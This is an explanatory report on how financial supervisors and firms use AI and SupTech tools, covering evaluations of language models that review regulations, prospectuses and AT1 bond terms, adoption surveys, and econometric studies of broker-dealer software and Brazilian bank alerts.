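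### Wrong and invented statements

It is harder to measure whether a written answer is right. Deußer and colleagues used an existing score, which small language models calculate by comparing the answer with the retrieved passages:

score = (E − C + O + 1) / 3

E measures how far the passages support the sentences in the answer, C measures how far they contradict them, and O is the share of the obligations in the passages that the answer covers. The researchers then ran the same questions without giving the model any passages. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

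| | With passages | Without passages |
|---|---|---|
| Support (E) | 0.894 | 0.883 |
| Contradiction (C) | 0.189 | 0.081 |
| Obligations covered (O) | 0.301 | 0.169 |
| Score | 0.668 | 0.657 |

The overall scores are almost the same with and without the passages. But the answers written without passages, though plausible as regulatory prose, misstated obligations, left out conditions and cited nothing. They scored well because vague remarks about compliance contradict very little, and because a long rulebook nearly always contains some sentence that resembles them. An authority that relied on this score could choose a product that makes up its answers. Running the test again without the documents is an easy way to check whether a score is meaningful.

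Omissions may be a bigger problem than inventions. Qwen2.5-7B's answers covered only 30% of the obligations in the passages it was given. Some of those obligations may not have been relevant to the question, but a supervisor can't tell from a fluent answer which ones are missing. Further training on at most 200 examples raised coverage to 41% but lowered the model's score on questions about Australian court cases from 0.64 to 0.58. A firm that works under several sets of rules might therefore have to train a version for each.

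The models in this test were all small, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to how often the largest models make mistakes. Deußer and colleagues chose small models because many firms can't send confidential questions to an outside company and have to run models on their own computers. The results matter to any institution with the same restriction, including many supervisors. Data security was among the obstacles supervisors mentioned most often in Prenio's survey. BIS's *Project AISE*, which explores AI tools for the supervision of retail payments, avoids the problem by using only synthetic data.

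The authorities in the survey named inaccurate information and user acceptance as the main challenges in integrating language models into supervision. The two are connected, because staff who catch a tool in a few errors will stop trusting it. Staff also need to be able to explain their decisions. Several authorities were therefore building chatbots that cite their sources, and Prenio writes that in one case this eliminates the "black-box" phenomenon common in other chatbots.

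A supervisor can use a citation to find the source passage, but that passage may not support the answer, and the search may have missed another passage that contains an exception. Software can easily confirm that a quotation appears word for word in the source, but a person usually has to judge whether it supports the claim.

### Checking prospectuses against fixed criteria

A model is easier to test when each question has a definite answer. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, takes securities as collateral when it lends to banks and must check that each one is eligible. This work is very similar to document review, although it is not supervision. The evidence is scattered through prospectuses that can be hundreds of pages long, and some print German and English side by side.

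*LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig, 2026) tests two language models on six simplified criteria, such as whether the currency is allowed and whether the issuer must repay the full amount. For the simpler criteria, the model first extracts the relevant detail and an exact quotation. In a second request, which leaves out the rest of the document, the model assesses whether that detail meets the criterion. This makes it harder for the model to rely on prior knowledge of the issuer. Ordinary code then combines the results, and a security is eligible only if it meets all six criteria.

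| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, trained on hand-labelled text | 70% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90% | 80% |
| Command-R 08-2024 | 91% | 82% |

Precision here is the share of accepted documents that were eligible. About 71% of the test documents were eligible, so accepting every document would have given a precision of 71%, slightly higher than the older system's. The language models' precision was clearly higher than that. They also needed no labelled training data, so staff can change a criterion by rewriting the instructions.

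Hamotskyi and colleagues describe the system as conservative because a document that fails any criterion goes to a person instead of being accepted. But the published figures imply that Command-R still accepted roughly 15 ineligible documents, out of 82 in the test. A central bank that relied on the model's acceptances would take some ineligible collateral, so it would need to check at least a sample of the accepted documents as well as reviewing the rejected ones.

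### Comparing contracts with the rules

A contract can also depart from the rules in ways that nobody has listed in advance. In the BIS bulletin *Supervisory screening with large language models*, Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro to look for such departures in the terms of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds.

Banks issue AT1 bonds to meet part of their capital requirements. The bonds have no repayment date, and the bank can cancel the interest. If the bank's capital falls below a set level, or the authorities decide that the bank is no longer viable, investors lose their money or receive shares instead. The rules set out when this must happen, but the bond's prospectus contains the actual terms. If the two differ, the authorities may find during a crisis that they can't impose losses as they expected, or that they face a lawsuit for doing so.

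The analyst gives the model the full set of rules, the full prospectus and a fixed prompt. The prompt tells the model to use only these documents, quote both texts word for word and explain how each difference could matter when the bank is under stress. There is no retrieval step, so a search can't miss a relevant clause. But a model may still overlook things in a long text. Hamotskyi and colleagues found that their models did better on shorter prospectuses, even though the longer ones fitted within the models' input limit.

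GPT-5.5 Pro sorts each difference into one of five types. Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil, in *Online annex for BIS Bulletin no 134*, give an example of each:

| Type | Rule | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | Investors take losses before the bank gets public support | Only support that improves the bank's capital counts |
| Expansion | Losses fall on the sum invested | Losses also fall on interest already owed |
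| Omission | The write-down must happen without delay, and within one month | Gives the one-month limit but not "without delay" |
| Ambiguity | The write-down is permanent, with a narrow exception | The write-down applies "whether or not on a permanent basis" |
| Contradiction | Shareholders need not lose everything first | Shareholders must take losses first |

None of these labels means the bank has broken a rule. Most prospectuses add detail, and the rules often leave room for choice. Lawyers and supervisors have to decide whether a difference is allowed and whether it matters.

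A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it chooses its words partly at random. Perez-Cruz and colleagues therefore ran each comparison five times independently. They merged findings that described the same difference and ranked them by how many runs they appeared in.

They applied this to 10 of Europe's largest banks, six in the EU, three in Britain and one in Switzerland. The model returned 576 findings, which came down to 193 distinct differences after merging:

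| Appeared in | Differences |
|---|---|
| One run | 56 |
| Two runs | 31 |
| Three runs | 27 |
| Four runs | 34 |
| All five runs | 45 |

The researchers focused on the 79 differences that appeared in at least four runs, or about eight per bank. About two-thirds concerned the events that trigger losses for investors. A lawyer could review eight pairs of quoted clauses far more quickly than a whole prospectus and the rules behind it. The other 114 differences remain on the ranked list for anyone who has time to read them.

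### Credit Suisse and Yes Bank

Perez-Cruz and colleagues tried the method on two banks whose AT1 bonds had already led to court cases, to see whether it would find differences that matter.

The Swiss rules required the terms of these bonds to allow a full write-off before the bank received public support. Credit Suisse's 2014 prospectus added the condition that the support had to improve the bank's capital adequacy, or be about to. The model flagged this added condition as a narrowing in all five runs. In March 2023 Credit Suisse received emergency liquidity, meaning cash to pay what was falling due. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, decided that this met the condition and ordered the bank to write off bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. Bondholders disagreed, and their legal challenge was still under way in August 2026.

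India's Yes Bank issued AT1 bonds in 2013, 2016 and 2017. The 2013 bond followed rules that required shareholders to take losses before bondholders. The Reserve Bank of India dropped that requirement in 2015, and the later bonds reflected the change. When the authorities rescued Yes Bank in March 2020, holders of the 2016 and 2017 bonds lost 84 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion), while the 2013 bond survived. Investors seem to have largely overlooked the difference beforehand, since the 2013 bond traded at yields close to those of the others until 2019.

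The researchers compared all three prospectuses with the rules in force in 2020. In all five runs, the model flagged the order of losses in the 2013 bond as a contradiction, and it reported no such problem for the later bonds. That label is debatable because the newer rules stopped requiring shareholders to bear losses first but still allowed a bond to require it. The clause therefore also fits the bulletin's definition of a narrowing, which is a condition that the rule does not impose. Supervisors probably shouldn't rely much on counts of each type of discrepancy.

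GPT-5.5 Pro may have learned about both disputes in training, or it could have looked them up online. It might then have reported the disputed clause from memory without comparing the texts. The researchers therefore removed names, dates and other identifying details from the documents. (They left them in for the 10 large banks, as a supervisor would.)

A model might recognise a famous clause even without names, so Perez-Cruz and colleagues ran a second check with the names left in. They rewrote the prospectus to match the rule and repeated the comparison. Then they restored the original prospectus, rewrote the rule to match it, and compared them again. A model that was only recalling the dispute would have kept reporting the difference, but the finding disappeared in both tests for both banks.

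This is a good check that could be used in other tests of language models. It rules out simple recall, but not a subtler kind of hindsight. A model trained on years of commentary about Credit Suisse may have learned to look closely at conditions on public support. It would then find the clause when it was there and correctly report nothing when it wasn't. A supervisor in 2014 would have had no such commentary to learn from, and the next dispute may depend on a kind of clause that nobody has written about yet. Repeating the test with a model trained before March 2023 would help to show whether hindsight affected the Credit Suisse result, though an older model would also be weaker in general.

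### Recurrence and correctness

Repeating the analysis filters out random errors, but a difference that appears in all five runs may still not be real. The runs use the same model, prompt and documents, so if the model misreads a clause in one run, it may well misread it in the others.

It can also push real differences down the list. Suppose the model notices a certain clause with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance that it appears in at least four of the five is:

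5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 0.9, this is 92%. If p is 0.6, it is only 34%, so a supervisor who read only the top of the list would usually miss a clause that the model detected more often than not. The differences that a model detects only some of the time are presumably the subtle ones, which a busy lawyer may also overlook.

Two successes are also very weak evidence of how often the method misses something. A tool that caught half of all important clauses would have one chance in four of catching both of these. The researchers chose the cases because the disputed clauses were already known, and they knew which finding to look for. A supervisor without that knowledge would have had to pick it out from the rest of the list. Ranking by recurrence wouldn't have been enough, since 45 differences at the 10 large banks also appeared in all five runs, and nobody knows yet which of them, if any, will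 matter.

Perez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that similar comparisons could help with other work, such as checking whether a country's laws match international standards on bank capital or money laundering. But they say that authorities should first test the method on documents that supervisors and lawyers have assessed independently, to learn how many of the highly ranked differences the experts consider important and how many important ones the list omits. The results would also help authorities decide how many runs a difference must appear in and how much of each prospectus someone still has to read in full.

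For such a test to measure what the model misses, the experts would have to read the whole prospectus before seeing the model's list. This is slow and expensive, but an authority would only need to do it for a sample. It could add to the sample cheaply by planting differences in prospectuses that match the rules, much as the researchers removed differences here, but this would only cover kinds of differences that somebody has already thought of.

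## How much do supervisors rely on these tools today?

Most supervisory authorities that answer surveys have at least one SupTech tool, and many have tried AI, but few depend on AI to do their work. Adoption figures in surveys from 2024 to 2026 range from 2% to about 75%, mostly because the surveys covered different authorities and measured different things.

### What the surveys counted

The best-known figures come from the Cambridge SupTech Lab, part of the University of Cambridge, which surveys authorities for its *State of SupTech Report*. The Lab counted 171 authorities in 107 countries with live SupTech in 2024. By December 2025 the count had reached 197 authorities in 140 countries, up from 54 authorities in 2022 (Wellington and Resch, 2025, *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers*). An authority is counted if it has one live tool, even one that doesn't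 use AI, such as a dashboard that maps access to banking.

These totals must include authorities that answered in earlier years, because the Lab surveyed only 139 authorities in 2024 and 148 in 2025, fewer than it reports as having tools. Its 2024 report drew on 228 authorities over three years. The 2025 report drew on 312 over four, as Lehtmets (2025) notes in *InsurTech4Good.com Weekly Newsletter*. If those are the right denominators, the share with a live tool fell from 75% to 63% while the count rose. The share probably fell because the survey reached authorities with less technology, not because any gave up their tools. Some of the growth since 2022 may likewise come from surveying more authorities.

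Other surveys asked about AI specifically. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2026) asked 130 regulators between October 2025 and January 2026 how far they had got with AI. A 2026 S&P Global report by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues gives the answers on generative AI from the 148 authorities that the Lab surveyed in 2025. Central Banking, a trade publication, surveyed 35 institutions for its 2026 benchmark, and Prenio surveyed 42 authorities in early 2025. The table runs roughly from the loosest definition of use to the strictest.

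| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge SupTech Lab, 2025 | 312 authorities over four years | A live SupTech tool, with or without AI | 63% |
| Central Banking, 2026 | 35 institutions | Any use of AI in supervision | 74% |
| Prenio, early 2025 | 42 authorities | Generative AI in use | 29% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2025–26 | 130 regulators | AI at an advanced stage | About 20% |
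| Fernández and colleagues, 2025 | 148 authorities | Generative AI in at least limited deployment | 18% |
| Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024 | 76 authorities | AI fully deployed | 7% |
| Fernández and colleagues, 2025 | 148 authorities | Generative AI in sustained deployment | 2% |
| Prenio, early 2025 | 42 authorities | Generative AI that a process requires | 2% |

Central Banking's figure stands out. It was 24% a year earlier, so the published percentages imply a rise from about 8 institutions to 26. Different institutions may have answered each time, which matters a lot in a sample this small. The question also covered minor uses of AI. Summarising was the most common use, so an institution where inspectors paste news articles into a chatbot presumably counts. *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation*, Central Banking's report on the previous year's benchmark,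 says that 12 of 33 institutions used no SupTech and that the rest mostly used it to collect and check data. Much of the new AI use is therefore probably general office software.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked respondents to rate their whole organisation's use of AI. About 8% reported little or no AI, 40% were exploring it and 33% were running pilots. The advanced group consisted of the 18% that were "scaling" and the 2% that were "transforming". These are self-assessments, and authorities with an interest in AI were probably more likely to answer.

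The same survey also asked about particular tasks, where the figures are lower:

| Task | AI fully deployed | AI in pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-money-laundering supervision | 10% | 17% |
| Market surveillance and misconduct | 9% | 22% |
| Solvency and liquidity risk | 6% | 11% |
| Monitoring of systemic risk | 4% | 16% |

No task had a higher rate of full deployment than anti-money-laundering supervision. The early warning and network models that researchers have studied closely fall mainly in the last two rows of the table, where about one authority in twenty reports AI in full operation. The true figure could be somewhat higher. The survey counts logistic regression as machine learning, but officials who have long used it may not think of it as AI and so may not have reported it.

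### Richer and poorer countries

Adoption is much lower in emerging and developing economies. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 10% of regulators there were at an advanced stage with AI, compared with 33% in advanced economies.

CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion* (2026) gives two larger figures, 85% and 53%, but defines them inconsistently. Its summary presents them as the shares of authorities that use "AI-powered" SupTech, while the body presents them as the shares that use SupTech of any kind. The body must be right, because the same Cambridge data show only 30% of authorities in emerging and developing economies piloting AI tools or deploying them on a limited basis. That share is still up sharply from 17% in 2024.

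The World Bank surveyed 27 authorities in these economies in 2025, 17 of them in Africa. According to CGAP, none of the African authorities had deployed AI in core supervision. The World Bank's summary says that staff commonly used generative AI to draft and summarise, but that the authorities with more advanced tools had generally been experimenting with AI for six to eight years. If that much practice is necessary, authorities that start now won't catch up quickly by buying a language model.

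Some supervisors have more basic work to do before they can use these tools. Wellington and Resch describe a review of Mongolia's Financial Regulatory Commission by Regnology, a company that sells reporting technology. The review found that staff did core tasks in Excel, with many manual steps and few checks on data quality. Regnology recommended automating data reporting first. The company stands to gain from that advice, but it seems sound, since a model can't do much with unchecked figures.

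### Having a tool and depending on it

The best evidence on how much supervisors depend on these tools comes from Prenio, who surveyed 32 authorities in early 2024 and interviewed eight of them. Twenty-three authorities (72%) had at least one tool they considered successfully deployed. Only 17 (53%) had one that was critical, which nearly all of them took to mean that they could not carry out a supervisory process, or part of one, without it.

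The first of these figures is less informative than it looks. Every authority that assessed its tools reported a success, and the other nine had made no assessment. Nearly all the assessments judged success mainly by how much staff used the tool, and very few counted the problems it had helped to find.

Most of the critical tools took over a tedious step that supervisors already had to do. One authority oversees many small banks and other lenders, which sometimes put loans in the wrong risk category. Its staff could check only samples by hand, but a machine learning tool now checks each lender's entire loan book. Another authority uses network analysis on reports of suspicious transactions to find clusters of people and the firms they deal with. A third uses a language tool to flag possible problems in questionnaires from people who want to run a bank.

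Tools that failed to catch on had more varied problems:

- A tool for analysing board minutes had learned from only two and a half years of minutes in differing formats, and often missed the main ideas. Supervisors couldn't run it themselves and had to send the minutes to a separate data unit.
- A central store of supervisory data attracted more interest than expected, but staff needed to know a database language to use it, and few did.
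- A program that drafted working papers and letters to firms spread slowly because supervisors lacked confidence in it.
- Social media monitors were easy to build, but some platforms then blocked the automated collection of posts. Supervisors had never relied on such posts anyway, so the monitors gave them an extra task.

Poor accuracy explains only part of this list. Supervisors may well use a mediocre tool inside the system they already work in more than a better one that requires emailing another department.

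Tools that assess financial risk seem to be hard to introduce but valuable once in place. Fewer than half of the authorities with a successful tool had one that assessed financial risk, compared with almost two thirds of those with a critical tool. Prenio notes that these tools drew on detailed records, such as data on individual loans, which the authorities had been collecting for years. Supervisors may also resist these tools more, because having a tool point out risks can make them feel that their competence is in doubt.

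Generative AI had barely begun this transition a year later. Of the 42 authorities that Prenio surveyed in early 2025, 32 were experimenting with it, developing it or using it, including 12 that had it in use. Most of the 12 let supervisors choose whether to use it. One authority had a tool that staff needed to complete a process. Both of Prenio's surveys went to members of an informal network of the authorities most active in SupTech, so the share among all the world's supervisors is probably lower still.

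Formal requirements can understate dependence, though. Suppose an authority gives ten inspectors an optional tool that cuts the time to review a file from five days to one. After two years, the authority has doubled the number of files it reviews and moved three inspectors to other work. No rule requires the tool, but the remaining seven inspectors could not review that many files without it. This dependence might not show up in any of these surveys. It would help to ask authorities what they would have to stop doing if a tool were switched off for a month.

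### What goes with wider use

Gambacorta and colleagues examined why some authorities get further with SupTech than others. They used the Lab's 2024 survey, which asked authorities how far they had taken each of 104 possible uses. A proof of concept tests whether an idea could work, a prototype is a working model, and a deployed tool is part of daily operations.

Abhi, a Pakistani technology company, built a proof of concept for a central bank in the Middle East. The tool reads complaints from the public in Arabic or English, including handwritten ones, and turns each into a structured record with a summary in both languages. Wellington and Resch report that, in December 2025, the bank was still exploring whether to put it into operation.

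The 112 authorities in the study had an average of seven deployed tools, but many had none and one had 45. Gambacorta and colleagues therefore used a two-stage "hurdle" model, which treats getting started and doing more as separate questions:

P(Y = 0) = 1 − p

P(Y = y) = p × f(y) / (1 − f(0)), for y = 1, 2, 3, …

Y is the number of tools an authority has, and p is the probability that it has at least one. The distribution f is negative binomial, which suits counts that vary widely. Dividing by 1 − f(0) rescales the probabilities to exclude zero, because the second stage covers only authorities with at least one tool.

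Suppose 70% of authorities have at least one tool, and those authorities have ten on average. The average across all authorities is then 0.7 × 10 = 7. It could rise because more authorities adopt their first tool or because existing users add more, and these two changes may have different causes.

In the first stage, authorities that only supervise banks were 23 percentage points more likely than central banks to have deployed a tool, though the evidence is fairly weak. Gambacorta and colleagues suggest that this is because supervision in a central bank competes with other functions for resources. Larger authorities were more likely to have built a prototype but no more likely to have deployed a tool.

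In the second stage, authorities with a dedicated SupTech unit had 6.5 more deployed tools than those without one. The margin of error runs from about 2.5 to 10.5 tools, so the link is reasonably clear but its size is uncertain. About half of the authorities had such a unit.

Authorities with written strategies for digital transformation, data governance and SupTech had about 20 more deployed tools according to the paper's summary, and 24 more according to its detailed results. They also reported fewer difficulties in designing and introducing tools. But the margin of error on the 24 runs from about 8 to 40, and at most 29 of the 112 authorities had all three strategies, since only 29 had one for SupTech.

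Each strategy by itself was associated with eight or nine fewer deployed tools than having no strategy. Gambacorta and colleagues conclude that a single strategy is not enough, but taken literally, the results imply that an authority would do best to write no strategy until it could write three at once, which is hard to believe. Authorities with a single strategy may be the ones that have just started, or 112 observations may be too few for the model.

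These findings are associations from one survey at one point in time. A dedicated unit may help an authority deploy tools, but an authority that already has 30 tools may also set up a unit to manage them. A generous budget or a determined governor could lead to both. Researchers could learn more by following the same authorities over several years to see whether the unit came before the tools. The Lab now has four years of surveys, so this may already be possible.

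The study's findings on AI rest on even fewer cases. Authorities that used a public cloud (computing power rented from an outside company) were 47 percentage points more likely to have an AI tool at any stage, from first exploration to full use. Fernández and colleagues cite this figure in explaining why supervisors lag behind banks. The comparison covers only 45 authorities, just five of which used a public cloud. Rented computing power plausibly makes AI easier to adopt, but five authorities are too few to establish by how much.

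Even a perfect count of tools would measure reliance poorly, because an authority with one essential tool relies on SupTech more than an authority with 20 tools that its staff rarely use.

### Tools in use in 2026

Fernández and colleagues describe an unnamed central bank that has deployed an AI agent, a system that can carry out several steps towards a goal by itself. The agent analyses the risks of supervised firms, identifies the most serious and suggests what a human analyst should do next. Reviews that used to take a week now take less than a day. The bank also now examines a wider range of risks, including some that a manual check might miss.

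Italy's securities regulator, CONSOB, worked with the University of Trento on a tool that looks for misleading environmental claims in green bond documents. The tool cut the time for each analysis from four hours to ten minutes. France's banking and insurance supervisor, the ACPR, has developed Veridic, which reads life insurance information sheets and ranks the products by complexity, so that supervisors can start with those that customers are least likely to understand.

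These time savings are large, but Fernández and colleagues don't report how many of the flagged risks or claims were real, or how many the tools missed. A ten-minute analysis that overlooks half of the misleading claims could be worse than a four-hour one that finds most of them. But if the quicker method lets a regulator check every bond, the regulator may still find more misleading claims in total. The authorities could find out how accurate the tools are by having staff analyse a sample of the same documents without them.

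South Korea's Financial Services Commission provides a platform called ASAP, which uses federated learning across about 130 financial institutions to detect telephone scams. ASAP combines SupTech and RegTech, since the authority supplies the platform and firms train the model. Its results would be especially valuable because Project Aurora tested this method only on simulated crimes.

It is unclear how common agents are. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 28% of regulators were at least piloting them. Fernández and colleagues found only a handful of supervisors testing them, mostly on low-risk internal work such as summarising meetings and helping to write code. People disagree about what counts as an agent, so a chatbot that can search a database may qualify in one survey but not another.

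Fernández and colleagues also looked at 390 SupTech products in an online catalogue, 304 of which involved AI. About 61% of the AI products were in use, compared with 76% of the others. The catalogue belongs to Digital Transformation Solutions, a company that helped write the report and co-publishes the Lab's survey. It is unlikely to be a representative sample, but the gap is consistent with the surveys, in which AI tools are more often on trial than in daily use.

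## What do studies that follow firms over several years show?

Most studies that follow firms over several years concern older technology. After a new rule on internal controls, American brokers spent heavily on business software, earned lower profits and received somewhat fewer complaints. In Brazil, banks reported more bad loans after supervisors followed up on automated alerts. Studies that track firms' use of AI for compliance are much harder to find, and the closest ones measure that use only indirectly.

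### Why follow firms over time?

Comparing firms at a single moment can mislead. Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues (2024), in *RegTech*, studied US broker-dealers, which trade securities for themselves and for customers. Roughly 5% of these firms hold their customers' money and securities, and the rest pass them on to another firm. Between 2010 and 2017, the firms that held customers' assets had about five times as many servers as the others and about ten times as many employees. They were also more than twice as likely to receive a complaint in a given year (21% against 9%). These averages don't show that technology causes complaints, because a firm with more employees also has more people whom customers might complain about.

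A one-off survey of authorities, such as the one that Gambacorta and colleagues used, has the same weakness.

Researchers can remove the effect of lasting differences between firms by comparing changes over time, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose a new rule applies to some firms but not others. The share of firms that receive a complaint each year falls from 30% to 24% among affected firms and from 20% to 18% among unaffected firms. These are falls of 6 and 2 percentage points, so the estimated effect of the rule is a fall of 4 points.

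The estimate is right only if complaints at the affected firms would have fallen by 2 points without the rule. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether complaints in the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. Even if they did, something else may have changed for the affected firms when the rule took effect, such as a wave of inspections. The rule may also have changed the unaffected firms, for example because staff moved from one group to the other.

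How firms came to be in the affected group also matters. A new chief executive may buy compliance software and also dismiss dishonest staff. The estimated effect of the software would then include the effect of the dismissals. Studies of a rule that forces some firms to act largely avoid this problem.

### A rule that made brokers buy software

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, changed its reporting rules for broker-dealers after several large frauds and the failure of MF Global, a firm that held customers' assets. Since 2014, managers of such firms have had to state that their internal controls give reasonable assurance of preventing or promptly detecting two kinds of breach: holding too few safe, liquid assets and failing to keep customers' property separate from the firm's own.

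To support that statement, a firm needs reliable records at all times. Many firms used systems they had built themselves years earlier and struggled to explain to auditors how these systems produced their reports. A common remedy was enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which combines a company's accounts, reporting, operations and staff records in one system.

This is a good setting for a comparison. The SEC decided who had to comply, and firms very rarely switch between holding and not holding customers' assets. All broker-dealers also have to disclose complaints and misconduct, including those outside the new requirement. Charoenwong and colleagues combined these records with commercial data on firms' software, servers, websites and jobs from 2010 to 2017. They estimated the effect of the rule with an equation of this form:

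yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λᵣₜ + β × Postₜ × Treatedᵢ + controls + εᵢₜ

- yᵢₜ is the outcome for firm i in year t, such as whether it received a complaint.
- αᵢ is the firm's usual level, which absorbs anything about the firm that stays the same.
- λᵣₜ absorbs whatever happened to all firms in region r that year, such as a local recession.
- Postₜ is 1 from 2014 onwards and 0 before, and Treatedᵢ is 1 for firms that hold customers' assets and 0 for the rest.
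- β is the estimated effect of the rule.
- εᵢₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The controls include the firm's size, its employees' average length of service and the share of them with past complaints. These are the main results, with margins of error worked out from the paper's standard errors:

| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Buying ERP software for the first time | +16 percentage points | +1 to +31 |
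| Number of servers | +19% | +3% to +35% |
| IT budget | +24% | +12% to +36% |
| Annual profit, relative to the firm's earlier capital | −14 percentage points | −27 to −1 |
| Chance of a complaint in a year | −4.4 percentage points | −7.3 to −1.5 |
| Chance of customer-reported misconduct in a year | −3.6 percentage points | −6.3 to −0.9 |

Both effects are in percentage points, although the paper describes the first as "16% more likely" and press accounts give the fall in complaints as 4%. The affected firms had a 21% chance of a complaint in an average year, so a fall of 4.4 points is a reduction of about a fifth.

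All of these effects are distinguishable from zero, but their sizes are uncertain. The true effect on first purchases of ERP software could be anywhere from negligible to twice the estimate.

### Who paid

Profit here means net income as a share of the firm's average capital before the rule. For example, yearly profit at a firm with $10 million in capital would fall from $2 million to about $0.6 million.

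Charoenwong and colleagues describe the fall as about a third of average profitability, but that average covers all broker-dealers. The firms subject to the rule made a small loss on average over the whole period, so the fall can't be meaningfully expressed as a share of their profits. The IT budget figures should also be treated with some caution, because the data supplier fills gaps with estimates based on factors such as a firm's age, industry and revenue.

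The cost fell mostly on firms outside the largest tenth by number of employees. Their IT budgets rose by 29% and their profits fell by 21 percentage points, though the evidence for the fall in profits is fairly weak. The largest tenth had no clear change in either. Profits fell about twice as much at firms that had less technology before the rule as at firms that had more.

One would expect this if much of the cost is fixed. If a new system costs $1 million whether a firm has 20 employees or 2,000, the small firm pays $50,000 per employee and the large one pays $500.

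Hiring also changed, as the share of jobs that called for skills in data, software, audit or compliance rose by nearly a tenth. Most of the increase was in technical jobs, and there was no clear rise in traditional compliance work.

### Fewer complaints

Charoenwong and colleagues argue that shared data explains why a rule about capital and custody would reduce complaints, even though most complaints concern unsuitable recommendations, misleading statements and trades the customer did not authorise. Once a firm has an orderly record of its trades, customers and employees, it can add other software that uses the same record. A manager could then notice, for example, that one adviser trades far more often than colleagues with similar clients.

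In a simplified version of their argument, suppose an ERP system costs 100. A tool for monitoring advisers, which needs the ERP system to work, costs another 5 and saves 10 in compensation to customers. Without the rule, the firm buys neither, because it would spend 105 to save 10. Once the rule makes it spend the 100 anyway, the tool is worth buying, and the firm ends up 95 worse off than before the rule instead of 100.

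The evidence fits this account. After the rule, the affected firms became 3 percentage points more likely to have communications software and about 11 points more likely to add new customer-management technology to their websites in a given year. Payroll and recruitment software, which has little to do with customers, showed no such difference. If the affected firms had been buying more software of every kind, its use should have risen too.

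To link the fall in complaints to technology, Charoenwong and colleagues built an index from firms' servers, ERP software and website tools. The rule raised this index by 0.173 at the affected firms and lowered their chance of a complaint by 4.42 percentage points. Dividing the second number by the first gives a fall of about 26 percentage points for each one-unit rise in the index.

That calculation attributes the whole fall to technology. But the SEC's new interest in these firms might also have made regulators and auditors watch them more closely, which could have improved behaviour without any software. Several tests count against this explanation:

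- Complaints from regulators did not fall at firms that served ordinary investors, and the change did not depend on how far these firms were from a regulator's office.
- The fall in complaints was about the same whether or not a firm's auditor had many other clients with complaints.
- Complaints about matters such as fraud, forgery and theft, which ought to interest auditors most, did not fall.

The third result suggests that, if technology caused the overall decline in complaints, it did little to reduce the most serious ones. These make up only about a tenth of the total, so the estimate is imprecise and a moderate fall could have gone undetected.

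The pandemic provided another test because managers could no longer watch employees in the office once they started working from home. Firms that already had better technology were less likely to receive complaints, and the difference was greatest in places with the most COVID-19 cases. Charoenwong and colleagues accept that closer attention from regulators or auditors may have played some part.

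Complaints also capture only the problems that customers notice and report. Better websites can raise or lower the number of complaints. A customer who can see every commission online may complain more, while one who can ask about it in a live chat may never file a formal complaint. The fall in misconduct is somewhat more reassuring because the measure counts only resolved cases, but these also start with a customer's report.

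The savings were small. At small firms, the increase in IT budgets was more than ten times the compensation and penalties that the firms avoided. A firm would therefore struggle to justify the spending by fewer complaints alone, although this comparison leaves out the value of a better reputation, which is hard to measure.

### Bigger firms

High fixed costs can lead small firms to sell their businesses. In 2014, larger firms that already had good technology became about twice as likely to buy another broker-dealer or an investment adviser. Smaller firms, and larger ones with weaker technology, did not make more acquisitions. Employees also became more likely to move from firms that did not hold customers' assets to firms that did.

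Charoenwong and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A market with four equal firms has an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly has an index of 100² = 10,000. They calculated the index for each county from the number of people employed by firms subject to the rule.

The index started from an average of nearly 3,500 across all counties, and it rose by about 290 points more in counties where these firms were important employers than it did elsewhere. The number of affected firms in those counties also fell by about 7%. Concentration barely changed among firms outside the rule, so customers who were happy to use one of them may have kept most of their choice. The study did not examine whether fees rose.

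The movement of staff slightly weakens the other results, because the rule also affected the comparison group, which lost some advisers to the firms subject to the rule. If those advisers were unusually careful, their move alone would have reduced complaints at the firms they joined and raised them in the comparison group. Few advisers moved, so this probably explains little of the difference between the groups.

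These results have two limits for supervisors interested in AI. First, the technology was mostly databases, servers and ordinary business software. Some of the communications tools can support AI, but the study recorded only whether a firm had such tools. Second, the SEC wanted to protect customers' assets when a broker fails, but the study did not measure whether those assets became safer.

The findings on cost may apply to AI better than the findings on misconduct do. A firm needs orderly data before it can use machine learning, so it would face many of the same fixed costs. Charoenwong and colleagues also suggest that large firms can build more accurate models because they have more customers to learn from, but they did not test this. If a supervisor required firms to use such tools, small firms might therefore bear a disproportionate share of the cost.

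### Brazilian banks after an alert

*The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) uses a similar method to study what happens when the supervisor has the technology. It draws on confidential records from the Central Bank of Brazil, which has run an early warning tool since the end of 2010. The central bank uses the tool between on-site inspections, which take place every one to three years.

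The system compares each institution's figures with its past figures and with those of similar institutions, and checks related figures against each other. For example, it might issue an alert if a bank's capital has dropped quickly but is still above the legal minimum, or if its branches' deposits don't add up to the parent bank's reported total. The exact method is confidential. A system with fixed thresholds could make all of these comparisons, so the study is not clear evidence about AI.

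An analyst who receives an alert describes the concern to a supervisory team, which contacts the bank through anything from an email to a visit. The central bank does not publicly announce the contact, fine the bank or explicitly require it to raise capital, so any effect probably comes from the supervisors' attention. The median bank resolved the concern in 25 days.

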